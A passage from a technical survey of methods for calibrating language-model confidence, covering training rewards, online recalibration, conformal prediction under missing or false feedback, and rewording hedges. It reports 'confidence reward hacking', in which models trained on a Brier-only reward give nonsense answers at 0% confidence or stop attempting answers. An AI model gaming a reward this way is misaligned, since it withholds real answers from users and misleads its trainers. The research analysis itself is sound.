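RLCR needs its correctness term because the Brier term alone can reward wrong answers. If a model honestly states the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, its expected Brier reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. The model can therefore get a perfect score by answering with nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four question sets with either the Brier score or the log loss as the only reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all of them.

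Even with a correctness term, the balance matters. If the Brier term has weight $k$, an honest model expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,\bigl[1 - k(1-p)\bigr],$$

which is negative when $p < 1 - 1/k$. With $k=1$, as in RLCR, this never happens. With $k=2$, any answer with less than an even chance loses on average, and the model does better to give up on that question.

On a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, doubling the weight had this effect. Compared with correctness training, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions, from 42.5% to 23.2% on medium ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. On one set of mathematics problems, where the model normally solved about half or fewer at every level of difficulty, it stopped attempting answers altogether, while on an easier set it lost almost no accuracy. Late in training, some replies consisted of "Unknown" with a confidence of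 0. With weight 1, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness training throughout.

A reward that in theory gives a model no incentive to hack it can still train the model poorly. One such reward, a mixture of the Brier score and log loss, left accuracy at 33% on the easier problems of the harder mathematics set, compared with 53% when the model was rewarded for correctness alone.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and answering pays only above a chance of $t$. Suppose a test picks $t$ at random, with density $2(1-t)$, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. Its average score is then

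$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2 \quad\text{if wrong.}$$

These are exactly RLCR's two payments. In effect, RLCR sets the model every abstention test at once, with more weight on the lenient ones.

Other weightings also make honesty optimal but penalize errors differently. RLCR penalizes a model equally for stating its confidence ten points too high or ten points too low. Tan and colleagues built some rewards that penalize overstatement less and others that penalize understatement less. Models trained with lighter penalties for overstatement generally leaned more toward overconfidence, so a developer who considers overconfidence the worse error can choose a reward that penalizes it more.

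### Confidence values a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled responses from three reasoning models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% gave a confidence below 0.5. They also prove that the strength of the training update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states that value. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, training hardly makes it say so more often, even when that answer would earn a high reward.

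This would explain why AUROC did not rise in the RLCR run described earlier. The model shifted its confidence among a few high values until its average confidence matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Their remedy is a round of supervised tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question fifty times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate on that question. If thirty of the fifty are right, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The tuning uses every target value equally often, so that the model practises stating low confidence, and it trains the model on the reasoning from right responses only. Starting reinforcement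 learning from the tuned model improved calibration and ranking for all five methods they tried, with comparable accuracy.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that confidence is hard to train when the model writes it as text, because the score for a sampled "90%" doesn't show whether the number should be higher or lower. Their method reserves two tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence. Because this is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly by regression. On programming problems, the method produced confidences across the whole range, whereas RLCR's clustered on a few values that right and wrong answers shared. The method requires a system that can read token probabilities.

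One outside comparison was much less favourable to RLCR. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and found an average ECE of 0.189 on five mathematics tests, against 0.130 for correctness training with a probe. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.517 and 0.054. Because the comparison is between a model's stated confidence and a trained probe's estimate, it does not isolate the effect of the reward. The RLCR model also answered only 17% of the science questions correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that something besides calibration had gone wrong.

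A second experiment in that study used the same kind of probe for every reward. With a Brier penalty on the final confidence, the ECE on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 0.224. Applying the penalty at several points along the reasoning cut this to 0.064. Wang, Zuo and colleagues propose instead rewarding the gap between the probe's confidence at points where the model would usually go on to a right answer and its confidence at points where it usually wouldn't. This gave an ECE of 0.061. On the 2025 problems, the difference between their reward and the repeated Brier penalty was larger, with ECEs of 0.123 and 0.171 respectively.

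### Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning

Supervised tuning can also follow reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. They tuned it on material from seven benchmarks, including examples in which the model judges whether one of its own answers is correct. Average ECE on the benchmarks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model judges its answer. They did not test percentages stated in text.

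Average accuracy also rose, from 78% to 82%, which by itself would lower the ECE of an overconfident model. On trivia questions without supporting documents, however, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, while ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, so the improvement there came from better confidence estimates rather than higher accuracy.

The difference between the two kinds of training follows from their scoring rules. Supervised tuning on "Yes" and "No" uses the log loss, which is proper. For comparison, Xie and colleagues also gave the model more reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its sampled "Yes" or "No" matched the verdict. A model that says "Yes" with probability $c$ then expects

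$$pc + (1-p)(1-c).$$

This reward is the improper absolute-difference rule again. Its expected value is linear in $c$ and is highest at $c=1$ when $p$ is above one half and at $c=0$ when $p$ is below it, so the reward pushes the model to state a confidence of 0 or 1.

Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth group, each model got about 45% of the answers right, but average confidence was 1.000 for the original model, 0.011 for the model with further reinforcement learning, and 0.457 for the one with supervised tuning.

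That difference matters for a system that looks up documents whenever confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised tuning, the same change raised that share from 2% to 84%, so the threshold could be used to control how often the system looked up documents.

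The claim that reinforcement learning had degraded the model's confidence is less well supported. Xie and colleagues did not measure Qwen3-4B before its original reinforcement learning, and the extra round of reinforcement learning lowered average ECE to 0.135, mainly because accuracy improved. The tuning data also came from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so the ECE of 0.034 was measured on kinds of question the model had been tuned on.

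### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching a shop and then buying an item. A person overseeing it needs to know early whether the attempt will succeed, and one sensible step is weak evidence that it will. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore asked a 7-billion-parameter agent at every step for the probability $c$ that the whole attempt would succeed. The label $y$ for every step was the final outcome of the attempt, and the reward included $1-(c-y)^2$ or a variant of it.

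In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, four versions of this reward cut the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. It was not making fewer errors, since it still completed only about 20% of its tasks. Stating 5.7% confidence at every step would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so at best they did modestly better than that constant.

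AUROC is a better test here because a constant confidence gets only 0.5, but an agent can still get a high AUROC without any insight into how an attempt is going. It may put higher confidence on easy tasks, or lower its confidence as the steps mount up. A successful attempt stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing one tends to run on. The shares above imply that failed attempts in ALFWorld were about four times as long as successful ones, so almost any late step belongs to a failure, and counting steps is enough to predict it.

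Hathidara separates these effects by restricting which steps to compare. Comparing average confidence across tasks measures only whether the agent recognises difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes the effect of position. Any remaining ability to rank successful attempts above failed ones is foresight about the attempt itself.

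The first experiments used one recorded attempt per task in ALFWorld, the text-adventure games of TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The table gives AUROC over all steps. The third column is for a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column is for the trained confidence after Hathidara removed the part those two measures could predict.

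| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and length only | Trained, with these removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Training still added something, since the last column stays above 0.5 in all three, but recordings with one attempt per task can't show whether this was foresight or a sense of how hard the task was.

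The live ALFWorld agent made several attempts at each task, so its confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task could be compared. Training raised AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790 on the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help predict success. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. But the agent became no better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, which was the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. Only seven to thirteen tasks had both outcomes before and after training, so a modest improvement could have been missed. In live TextWorld, this ability improved by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts. The trained confidence therefore looks more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person than for deciding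 when to abandon an attempt.

Hathidara also compared six forms of the confidence reward on the WebShop recordings. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.820 to 0.882, too close to distinguish, compared with 0.559 without a confidence reward. One of the six, the absolute difference, is not a proper scoring rule. It encourages overstated confidence, which AUROC does not measure, so its similar AUROC does not make it safe to use.

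### What trained confidence tracks

RLCR's confidence scores separated correct from incorrect answers about as well on unfamiliar questions as on HotpotQA (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.69), but its ECE was seven times as high on the unfamiliar questions. A study of what models learn from such training offers a possible reason.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and a probe read it from their activations. The target was the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated percentages correlated with this target at 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with it at 0.73 on held-out topics. Part of the difference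 may come from using a probe instead of stated percentages.

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, *output consistency*, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option. For $M$ options with probabilities $q_i$, it is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}{\ln M},$$

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. The formula doesn't involve the correct answer. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

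On medical questions, one 9-billion-parameter model's predictions of its accuracy correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with its true accuracy (0.81). It often predicted high accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted less than 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was near zero. On arithmetic, the same kind of training produced predictions that correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

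Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas the held-out medical questions came from different specialities. Testing each trained model on all the datasets supported this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, predictions were also closer to consistency when the question was further from the nearest training questions. This link is a correlation ($r = 0.49$) and depends on one measure of similarity.

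Consistency is a sensible signal to learn because a competent model is usually right when its probability is concentrated on one answer, and it can assess that concentration on any question. The models learned this signal early in training, while accuracy tracking came later and stayed local. To recognise that a firmly favoured answer is wrong, a model needs other evidence, such as past verdicts on similar questions. A model can absorb falsehoods in its training text as firmly as truths, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from within the model.

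Their models were much smaller than today's leading models and answered without written reasoning, which might expose some of these errors. But a better scoring rule would not remove the difficulty. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true probability that its answer is right, given what it can distinguish. If 85% of its firmly held answers are right and it can't tell which ones are wrong, the best confidence for all of them is 85%. Like the constant 69% earlier, that confidence is calibrated but doesn't identify any errors.

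After release, the same model may be asked about a subject in which only 60% of its firm answers are right. The probe's reading is the same for these answers as for earlier ones, so the confidence stays at 85%, which is now 25 points too high. Training on more subjects before release helps when the new questions resemble the ones it covered. When they don't, only checking whether the model's answers in the new subject are right can reveal the gap.

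## Updating calibration as outcomes arrive

When someone checks a model's answers in a new subject, a system can use each verdict to correct the confidence it gives next. In round $t$, the system states a confidence $p_t$ in an answer and then learns the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then updates its correction for round $t+1$. A fair test scores each $p_t$ before the system sees $y_t$.

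For now, suppose a correct label follows every answer. This is realistic for code, which a program can test immediately, but much less so for advice to a chatbot user.

### An opponent who chooses the outcomes

The worst case for any such system is an imaginary opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The opponent makes the event happen if the forecast is 50% or lower, and prevents it otherwise. The event then happens after every forecast of 30% and never after a forecast of 80%. At every level, the forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency, so the ECE is at least 0.5.

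The statisticians Oakes and Dawid made this point in 1985. It applies to any deterministic method, because an opponent who knows the method and the past data can work out the next forecast.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run, even when an opponent picks the outcomes, by choosing each forecast at random. The opponent may know the probability of each possible forecast but must pick the outcome before seeing which one is drawn. A year later, Foster showed that the random choice can be between two neighbouring values.

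To see why, suppose the forecaster uses the levels 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each level it keeps a running error: the number of events that followed forecasts at that level, minus the number expected. This error can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. So somewhere there are two neighbouring levels, $p$ and the higher $p'$, with an error $E \ge 0$ at $p$ and $E' \le 0$ at $p'$. The forecaster states $p$ with probability $w$ and $p'$ otherwise, choosing $w$ so that $wE = (1-w)|E'|$. Call this common value $k$. To first order, the expected change in the sum of the squared errors is

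$$2\bigl[wE(y-p) + (1-w)E'(y-p')\bigr] = 2k\bigl[(y-p)-(y-p')\bigr] = 2k(p'-p).$$

The outcome $y$ no longer appears, so the opponent's choice makes no difference. The remainder is proportional to the spacing between the levels, so finer levels make it smaller. For example, if the errors are +6 at 40% and −3 at 50%, the forecaster says 40% a third of the time and 50% two thirds of the time.

A calibration guarantee that holds when an adversary chooses outcomes to make the model miscalibrated holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those produced by a distribution shift. The guarantee is therefore useful for chatbots even though real users don't choose outcomes this way.

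But it doesn't make the forecasts informative, because Foster's forecaster doesn't use the question. When Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran his algorithm on historical rain records in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, in the long run it predicted the average frequency of rain, like the earlier model that always gives 69%. Practical methods therefore start from a confidence that already carries some information and use the outcomes to correct it.

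### Online Platt scaling

Online Platt scaling uses the same map as before, $q = \sigma(az+b)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the raw confidence, but keeps adjusting the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$. Its simplest form takes one small step down the log loss after each outcome:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(q-y)\,z, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta\,(q-y),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the parameters start at $a=1$, $b=0$, which leaves every confidence unchanged. The model gives an answer with 90% confidence, so $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and the answer is wrong. The slope falls to 0.80 and the intercept to −0.09. The next raw 90% becomes 84%. A raw 60% also falls, to 56%, because all confidence levels share the same two parameters. If the answer had been right, the next raw 90% would have risen only to 90.5%. When answers given at 90% are right nine times in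 ten, the large steps after wrong answers and the small steps after right ones cancel out on average.

Gupta and Ramdas use a faster method, the online Newton step, which also takes into account how sharply the loss has curved so far. They measure success by *regret*, the total log loss of the online forecasts minus that of the best single Platt map chosen in hindsight. For raw confidences between 1% and 99% and at least ten rounds, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

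$$2\,(e^{B} + 10B)\ln T + 1,$$

where $B$, at least 1, limits the size of the maps in the comparison ($a^2+b^2 \le B^2$). With $B = 1$ and 10,000 answers, this comes to about 0.024 per answer. The bound needs no assumption about how the questions or outcomes arise.

The guarantee for online Platt scaling is only as good as the best single map it compares with. If a model is overconfident for the first half of a stream and underconfident for the second, that map may suit neither half. Even on unchanging data, the best Platt curve can have the wrong shape. Online Platt scaling is also deterministic, so an opponent who chooses the outcomes can still make it miscalibrated.

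The online version can also reverse a ranking, because the slope $a$ can become negative, but this helps only when the whole ranking is backwards. In one simulation by Gupta and Ramdas, the inputs drifted until the original classifier's predictions were inversely related to the outcomes, and online Platt scaling reversed them.

### Calibeating

If a forecaster gives an event a probability between 70% and 80%, but events it put in that range have happened 85% of the time, the obvious correction is to forecast 85%. Foster and Sergiu Hart call this *calibeating* because it beats the original forecaster by improving its calibration. The original forecast only determines which group of past forecasts to use, and the outcomes in that group supply the new forecast.

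In terms of Murphy's decomposition, this removes most of the reliability error and keeps the resolution. Foster and Hart proved that the Brier score improves by roughly the squared calibration error of the original forecasts, minus a learning term that becomes negligible over a long stream. Kuleshov and Ermon had published the main idea in 2017, as Gupta and Ramdas acknowledge.

A second version runs a separate copy of Foster's randomised forecaster in each group and so withstands the opponent. With groups of width $\epsilon$, its expected calibration error after $T$ outcomes is at most

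$$\frac{\epsilon}{2} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\epsilon^2 T}}.$$

For groups ten points wide, the bound is 0.25 after 10,000 outcomes and 0.07 after a million. A bound of 0.25 is too loose to be very useful, so the case for calibeating at ordinary scales depends on experiments.

Gupta and Ramdas tested these methods on four public data sets. In one, the task was to predict which bank customers would take up a savings product. They sorted the 12,000 customers roughly by age and trained a classifier on the first thousand, so that later customers differed more and more from those in the training data. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the raw classifier, a Platt map fitted once, or one refitted at intervals. Adding the simple form of calibeating lowered the error further and reduced resolution only slightly. Refitting at intervals did almost as well as online Platt scaling on the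 real data, but much worse in some simulations. They tested no language models; the classifiers were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees.

### A test with language models

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, compared several online methods for correcting the stated confidence of nine language models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models. Each method first learned from one set of tasks with known outcomes, then kept learning on a different set. One test moved from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to the hard part of BigCodeBench, where programs must use outside libraries. The others moved from science questions to business questions with more answer options, and from grade-school to competition mathematics.

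MARGIN, Armstrong's own method, keeps two running averages for each model in each third of the confidence scale, one of accuracy and one of stated confidence. It corrects each new confidence score by multiplying it by the ratio of average accuracy to average confidence. If a model has averaged 90% confidence and 60% accuracy in the top third, the ratio is 0.67, and a new 90% becomes 60%. Each new answer counts for 4% of the average, so the last 25 or so answers make up most of it. When a third has few answers, MARGIN relies on the model's overall ratio.

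The table gives the ECE on the second set of tasks. Two of the methods use the past success rate at the same confidence level, which is the idea behind calibeating.

| Correction | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | Science to business questions | Grade-school to competition maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.668 | 0.187 | 0.262 |
| Success rate over the last 200 answers | 0.435 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
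| Success rate at that level, last 200 answers | 0.411 | 0.072 | 0.087 |
| Success rate at that level, older answers fading | 0.281 | 0.072 | 0.051 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| MARGIN | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.035 |

Every correction improved calibration. MARGIN clearly outperformed online Platt scaling on the programming tasks, but not on the business questions. In mathematics, most differences between the online methods were too small to show which was better. Armstrong didn't tune any of the methods for the new tasks. When the methods started on BigCodeBench without any history, online Platt scaling did better than MARGIN.

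The speed of forgetting seems to explain much of the table. Each model had answered at most 164 HumanEval problems, so a memory of 200 answers held at least as many old results as new ones for the first hundred new tasks. A shorter memory adapts faster to a sudden change, but mostly adds noise when little has changed. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's forgetting to give it a similarly long memory, its ECE on BigCodeBench rose from 0.13 to 0.47, while doubling its original speed lowered the ECE to 0.10. But in a test that kept the HumanEval problems and only made the checks stricter, the same doubling raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.049.

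These figures don't show whether confidence became better at identifying a given model's errors. On BigCodeBench, a single ratio per model did about as well as splitting the confidence scale into thirds. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that Platt scaling can produce a low ECE just by moving uninformative confidence scores to the average success rate. Armstrong pooled 100 random orderings of the tasks before computing each ECE, which lets calibration errors in opposite directions cancel, so a single run would probably have a higher ECE.

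Correcting each model's confidence separately can, however, improve comparisons between models. In a separate test on BigCodeBench, eighteen models answered the same tasks, and the ones that stated higher confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model was right and another wrong, the right one had the higher confidence only 42% of the time, counting ties as half. After correction, this rose to 63%. Although each model's answers stayed the same, a vote weighted by the corrected confidences chose a correct program on 28% of tasks, up from 14%. Ties account for a little of that gain.

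### Controlling how often a set misses

Online conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and uses outcomes to control how often the set leaves out the correct one. It doesn't produce a probability that any particular answer is right.

Each possible answer gets a score, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it, and the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than a threshold $r$. After each round the threshold moves by

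$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it, and $\alpha$ is the target miss rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005.

Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 45%, 28%, 17% and 10%. With a threshold of 0.70, the minimum probability for inclusion in the set is 30%, so the set contains only the first answer. If the second answer turns out to be correct, the set has left out the correct answer, so the threshold rises to 0.745 and the minimum falls to 25.5%. The same four probabilities would then produce a set of two answers.

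Nine hits undo one miss, so the threshold can settle only where one set in ten misses. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{miss rate} - \alpha = \frac{r_{T+1} - r_1}{\eta T}.$$

The threshold stays within a limited range. If it is high enough to admit every answer, a miss is impossible and the next update lowers it, and if it is so low that the set is empty, a miss is certain and the next update raises it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the miss rate over the first 1,000 rounds is therefore within 2.1 percentage points of 10%, whatever the questions or outcomes.

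As with calibrated forecasts, the guarantee alone does not make the sets useful. A system could return every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, and it would miss exactly 10% of the time. Small sets require scores that separate likely answers from unlikely ones.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) split long replies into separate claims and removed the most uncertain ones, aiming to leave a chosen share of replies with no false claims. One threshold for all subjects was too strict for replies about inventions and too lenient for those about landmarks. Adjusting the threshold to the prompt brought both closer to the target. "Adaptive" in the title refers to this adjustment, as they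 fit the thresholds once and don't update them from outcomes.

### What silence does

Everything so far has relied on a correct label for every answer. Suppose a system learns about misses only from user reports and counts silence as a hit. Users report half of the misses and make no false reports. With the same target and step size, the threshold stops drifting when reports arrive in 10% of rounds, because in a hundred rounds the ten reports raise it by 0.45 and the ninety rounds without a report lower it by 0.45. The system's records then show the 10% miss rate it aimed for, but the true rate is 20% because half of the misses go unreported.

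More generally, let $s$ be the share of misses that users report and $f$ the share of hits that they wrongly report as misses. If $m$ is the true miss rate, the threshold settles when $sm + f(1-m) = \alpha$, which gives

$$m = \frac{\alpha - f}{s - f}.$$

| Reports the system receives | Recorded miss rate | True miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every miss | 10% | 10% |
| Half of the misses | 10% | 20% |
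| Every miss and 5% of hits | 10% | 5.3% |
| Half of the misses and 5% of hits | 10% | 11.1% |

The records look the same in all four rows, so the problem can't be detected from them. In the last row, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If users report fewer than one miss in ten, even a true miss rate of 100% produces too few reports, and the threshold falls until the sets are empty.

A correction to a probability goes wrong in the same way. If 80% of answers are right and users report half of the wrong ones, counting every unreported answer as correct gives a recorded accuracy of 90%. Online Platt scaling would then converge to confidences that are ten percentage points too high on average.

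Ignoring rounds without feedback doesn't solve this, because the remaining labels may not be representative. For example, if a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and users report half of the wrong answers but confirm only one in eight of the right ones, the system receives about ten reports and ten confirmations. It would then estimate the model's accuracy at 50%.

Developers can introduce the same bias even with perfect labels. It may seem prudent to learn faster from failures than from successes. Armstrong proves that a running average with step $u$ after a success and $d$ after a failure settles around

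$$\frac{u\theta}{u\theta + d(1-\theta)}$$

when the true success rate is $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.8$, $u = 0.02$ and $d = 0.08$, that is 0.5. In one test on short programming problems, these two step sizes raised MARGIN's ECE from 0.029 to 0.274.

### False labels

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse what happens when some of the reports are false. They show that the distance from the target miss rate depends mainly on the imbalance between the two kinds of false report. Their bound contains the term

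$$\frac{|G_{0\to1} - G_{1\to0}|}{T},$$

where $G_{0\to1}$ counts hits reported as misses and $G_{1\to0}$ counts misses reported as hits. In 10,000 rounds with 2,000 misses, half of them unreported, this term is 0.10, exactly the gap between the true and the intended rate.

Their experiments used images, not language. In one, an image classifier chose among 100 labels, and each report of a hit or miss had the same chance of being reversed. The errors did not cancel out. Hits were far more common than misses, so most false reports recorded a hit as a miss, and the threshold kept rising. As reversals became more common, the sets grew towards all 100 labels and hardly ever missed.

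The first of their two repairs ignores reports that can't be true, such as a report that a set containing every label missed the correct one, or that an empty set included it. This made the sets smaller, but they were still larger than necessary.

The second repair creates rounds in which the correct report is known in advance. In the first 50 rounds, the system gave 45 sets containing every label, which had to include the right one, and five empty sets, which had to miss it. It compared the reports with these known outcomes to estimate how often reports were reversed. After correcting for that rate, it came close to the intended miss rate. If false reports come in long runs, the system has to repeat these checks. In a test on photo ratings, waiting too long between checks made the estimate out of date and the sets larger.

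Known cases are a good way to measure how reliable the reports are, but this correction could backfire when users stay silent, because it assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to be reported wrongly. If the only error is that users fail to report half of the misses, the 50 rounds would contain two or three false reports, an estimated error rate of about 5%. The system would then treat some genuine complaints as false alarms and settle when users report misses in 14% of rounds. The true miss rate would then be 28%, compared with 20% without the correction. Estimating the error rates for hits and misses separately would avoid this.

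### Missing labels

Sometimes the system at least has a record of which labels are missing. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) studies labels that arrive in each round only with a certain probability. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the system receives the true label only if its prediction set contained it, so a missing label means that the set left out the true label. Users give this kind of feedback when they pick the right item from a list of suggestions, provided that those who pick nothing do so because no suggestion was right.

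An ordinary lack of feedback is harder to interpret. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that the rounds with observed labels can't establish the miss rate on the rounds without them, unless there is an assumption about why the labels are missing. A better update rule doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

A system can also cause the problem by checking only the answers it uses. Armstrong repeated the BigCodeBench test with labels only for the model with the highest corrected confidence on each task. ECE rose from 0.130 to 0.465 for MARGIN and from 0.153 to 0.555 for online Platt scaling. Models that were rarely chosen kept corrections learned on the easier problems. Part of the increase may come from having fewer labels, since their number fell from almost 1,200 to at most 144. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen labels would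 have separated this effect from the effect of selection.

Random checks are the natural remedy. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) takes this to an extreme. In each round, its system either gives a set of answers or requests the true label, so it gets no feedback on the sets it gives. It chooses the rounds for requesting labels at random, which makes them representative of the rest. Each label shows which of the possible thresholds would have produced a set that included it, and the system gradually favours the thresholds that would have included the true label with the smallest sets.

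They tested this on requests to chatbots, which DistilBERT, a small language model, had to classify as safe or as one of thirteen kinds of risk. The developers had trained it only on plainly worded requests. Its accuracy was 79% on such requests and 59% on ones that people had disguised to get past a filter. With labels for about 5% of requests, the new method needed slightly larger sets than a method that saw every label.

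The formal guarantee is much weaker than the results. With 32 possible thresholds and the 8,584 plain requests, the expected share of rounds with a correct set is at least the chosen target minus 23 percentage points. A target of 90% therefore guarantees an expected share of only 67%, counting each request for a label as a failure. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of requests doesn't depend on the system's replies, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

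Randomly checking a chatbot's answers can give a better estimate of its error rate than a larger number of user complaints. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong. If users report half of the errors, counting the 1,000 complaints gives an apparent error rate of 10%. Checking 500 answers at random would find about 100 errors, which gives an estimate of 20% with a standard error of 1.8 points. However, someone has to find out whether those 500 answers are right.

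### Putting the number back into words

An outside recalibrator changes a confidence score that the reader may never see. If the model wrote that something is "certainly" true and the recalibrator lowers its confidence to 60%, the word "certainly" stays in the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite the answer so that its wording matches the corrected confidence.

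Different readers take "probably" to mean different things, so the method represents confidence as a Beta distribution over the probabilities readers might infer. Its mean $\mu$ is the average reading, and its concentration $\kappa$ is higher when readers agree more. The initial distribution can be based on the answer's wording, its token probabilities, or the agreement among twenty sampled answers. If fourteen of the twenty agree, $\mu$ is 0.7 and $\kappa$ is 20.

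Platt scaling then corrects $\mu$ using known outcomes and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. The system looks up the corrected distribution in a dictionary of hedging phrases. To build it, the researchers had a language model insert each phrase into unverifiable statements, and three other models rated how confident the results sounded. The system finds the thirty phrases with the closest averages and keeps the five whose full distributions fit best. Finally, a language model rewrites the answer using these phrases as a guide.

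Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five open models on an academic exam, reading questions and questions about common misconceptions. They fitted the Platt map on the first 30% of each set and tested it on the rest. Agreement among samples worked best, reducing the calibration error of the wording by 50%, 59% and 45% respectively. Maps fitted on one of the other sets reduced it by 30% to 62%. These sometimes did better than the set's own map, apparently when the set's own errors were too small to learn from.

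When the researchers removed the dictionary and gave the rewriting model only the corrected distribution, the wording matched the numbers less closely. Simply asking a model to hedge worked even worse.

The same three small language models that helped build the dictionary also judged the rewritten answers. The researchers checked these judges against human ratings of hedged language, but they didn't test whether people who read the rewritten answers relied on those answers more sensibly. They fitted each Platt map only once and didn't try an online version, which would let the wording follow new outcomes but would have the same dependence on honest and representative labels.

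## Adjusting confidence in use without knowing the right answers

Often nobody checks a chatbot's answers, or the check comes months later. Some methods therefore adjust confidence using only what the model produces. They compare its stated confidence with its P(True), or its first answer with a second one, and treat a mismatch as a sign that the confidence needs correcting. Several do this by *test-time training*, which updates the model's weights, or those of a small probe attached to it, on the questions it receives in use.

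### Moving stated confidence towards P(True)

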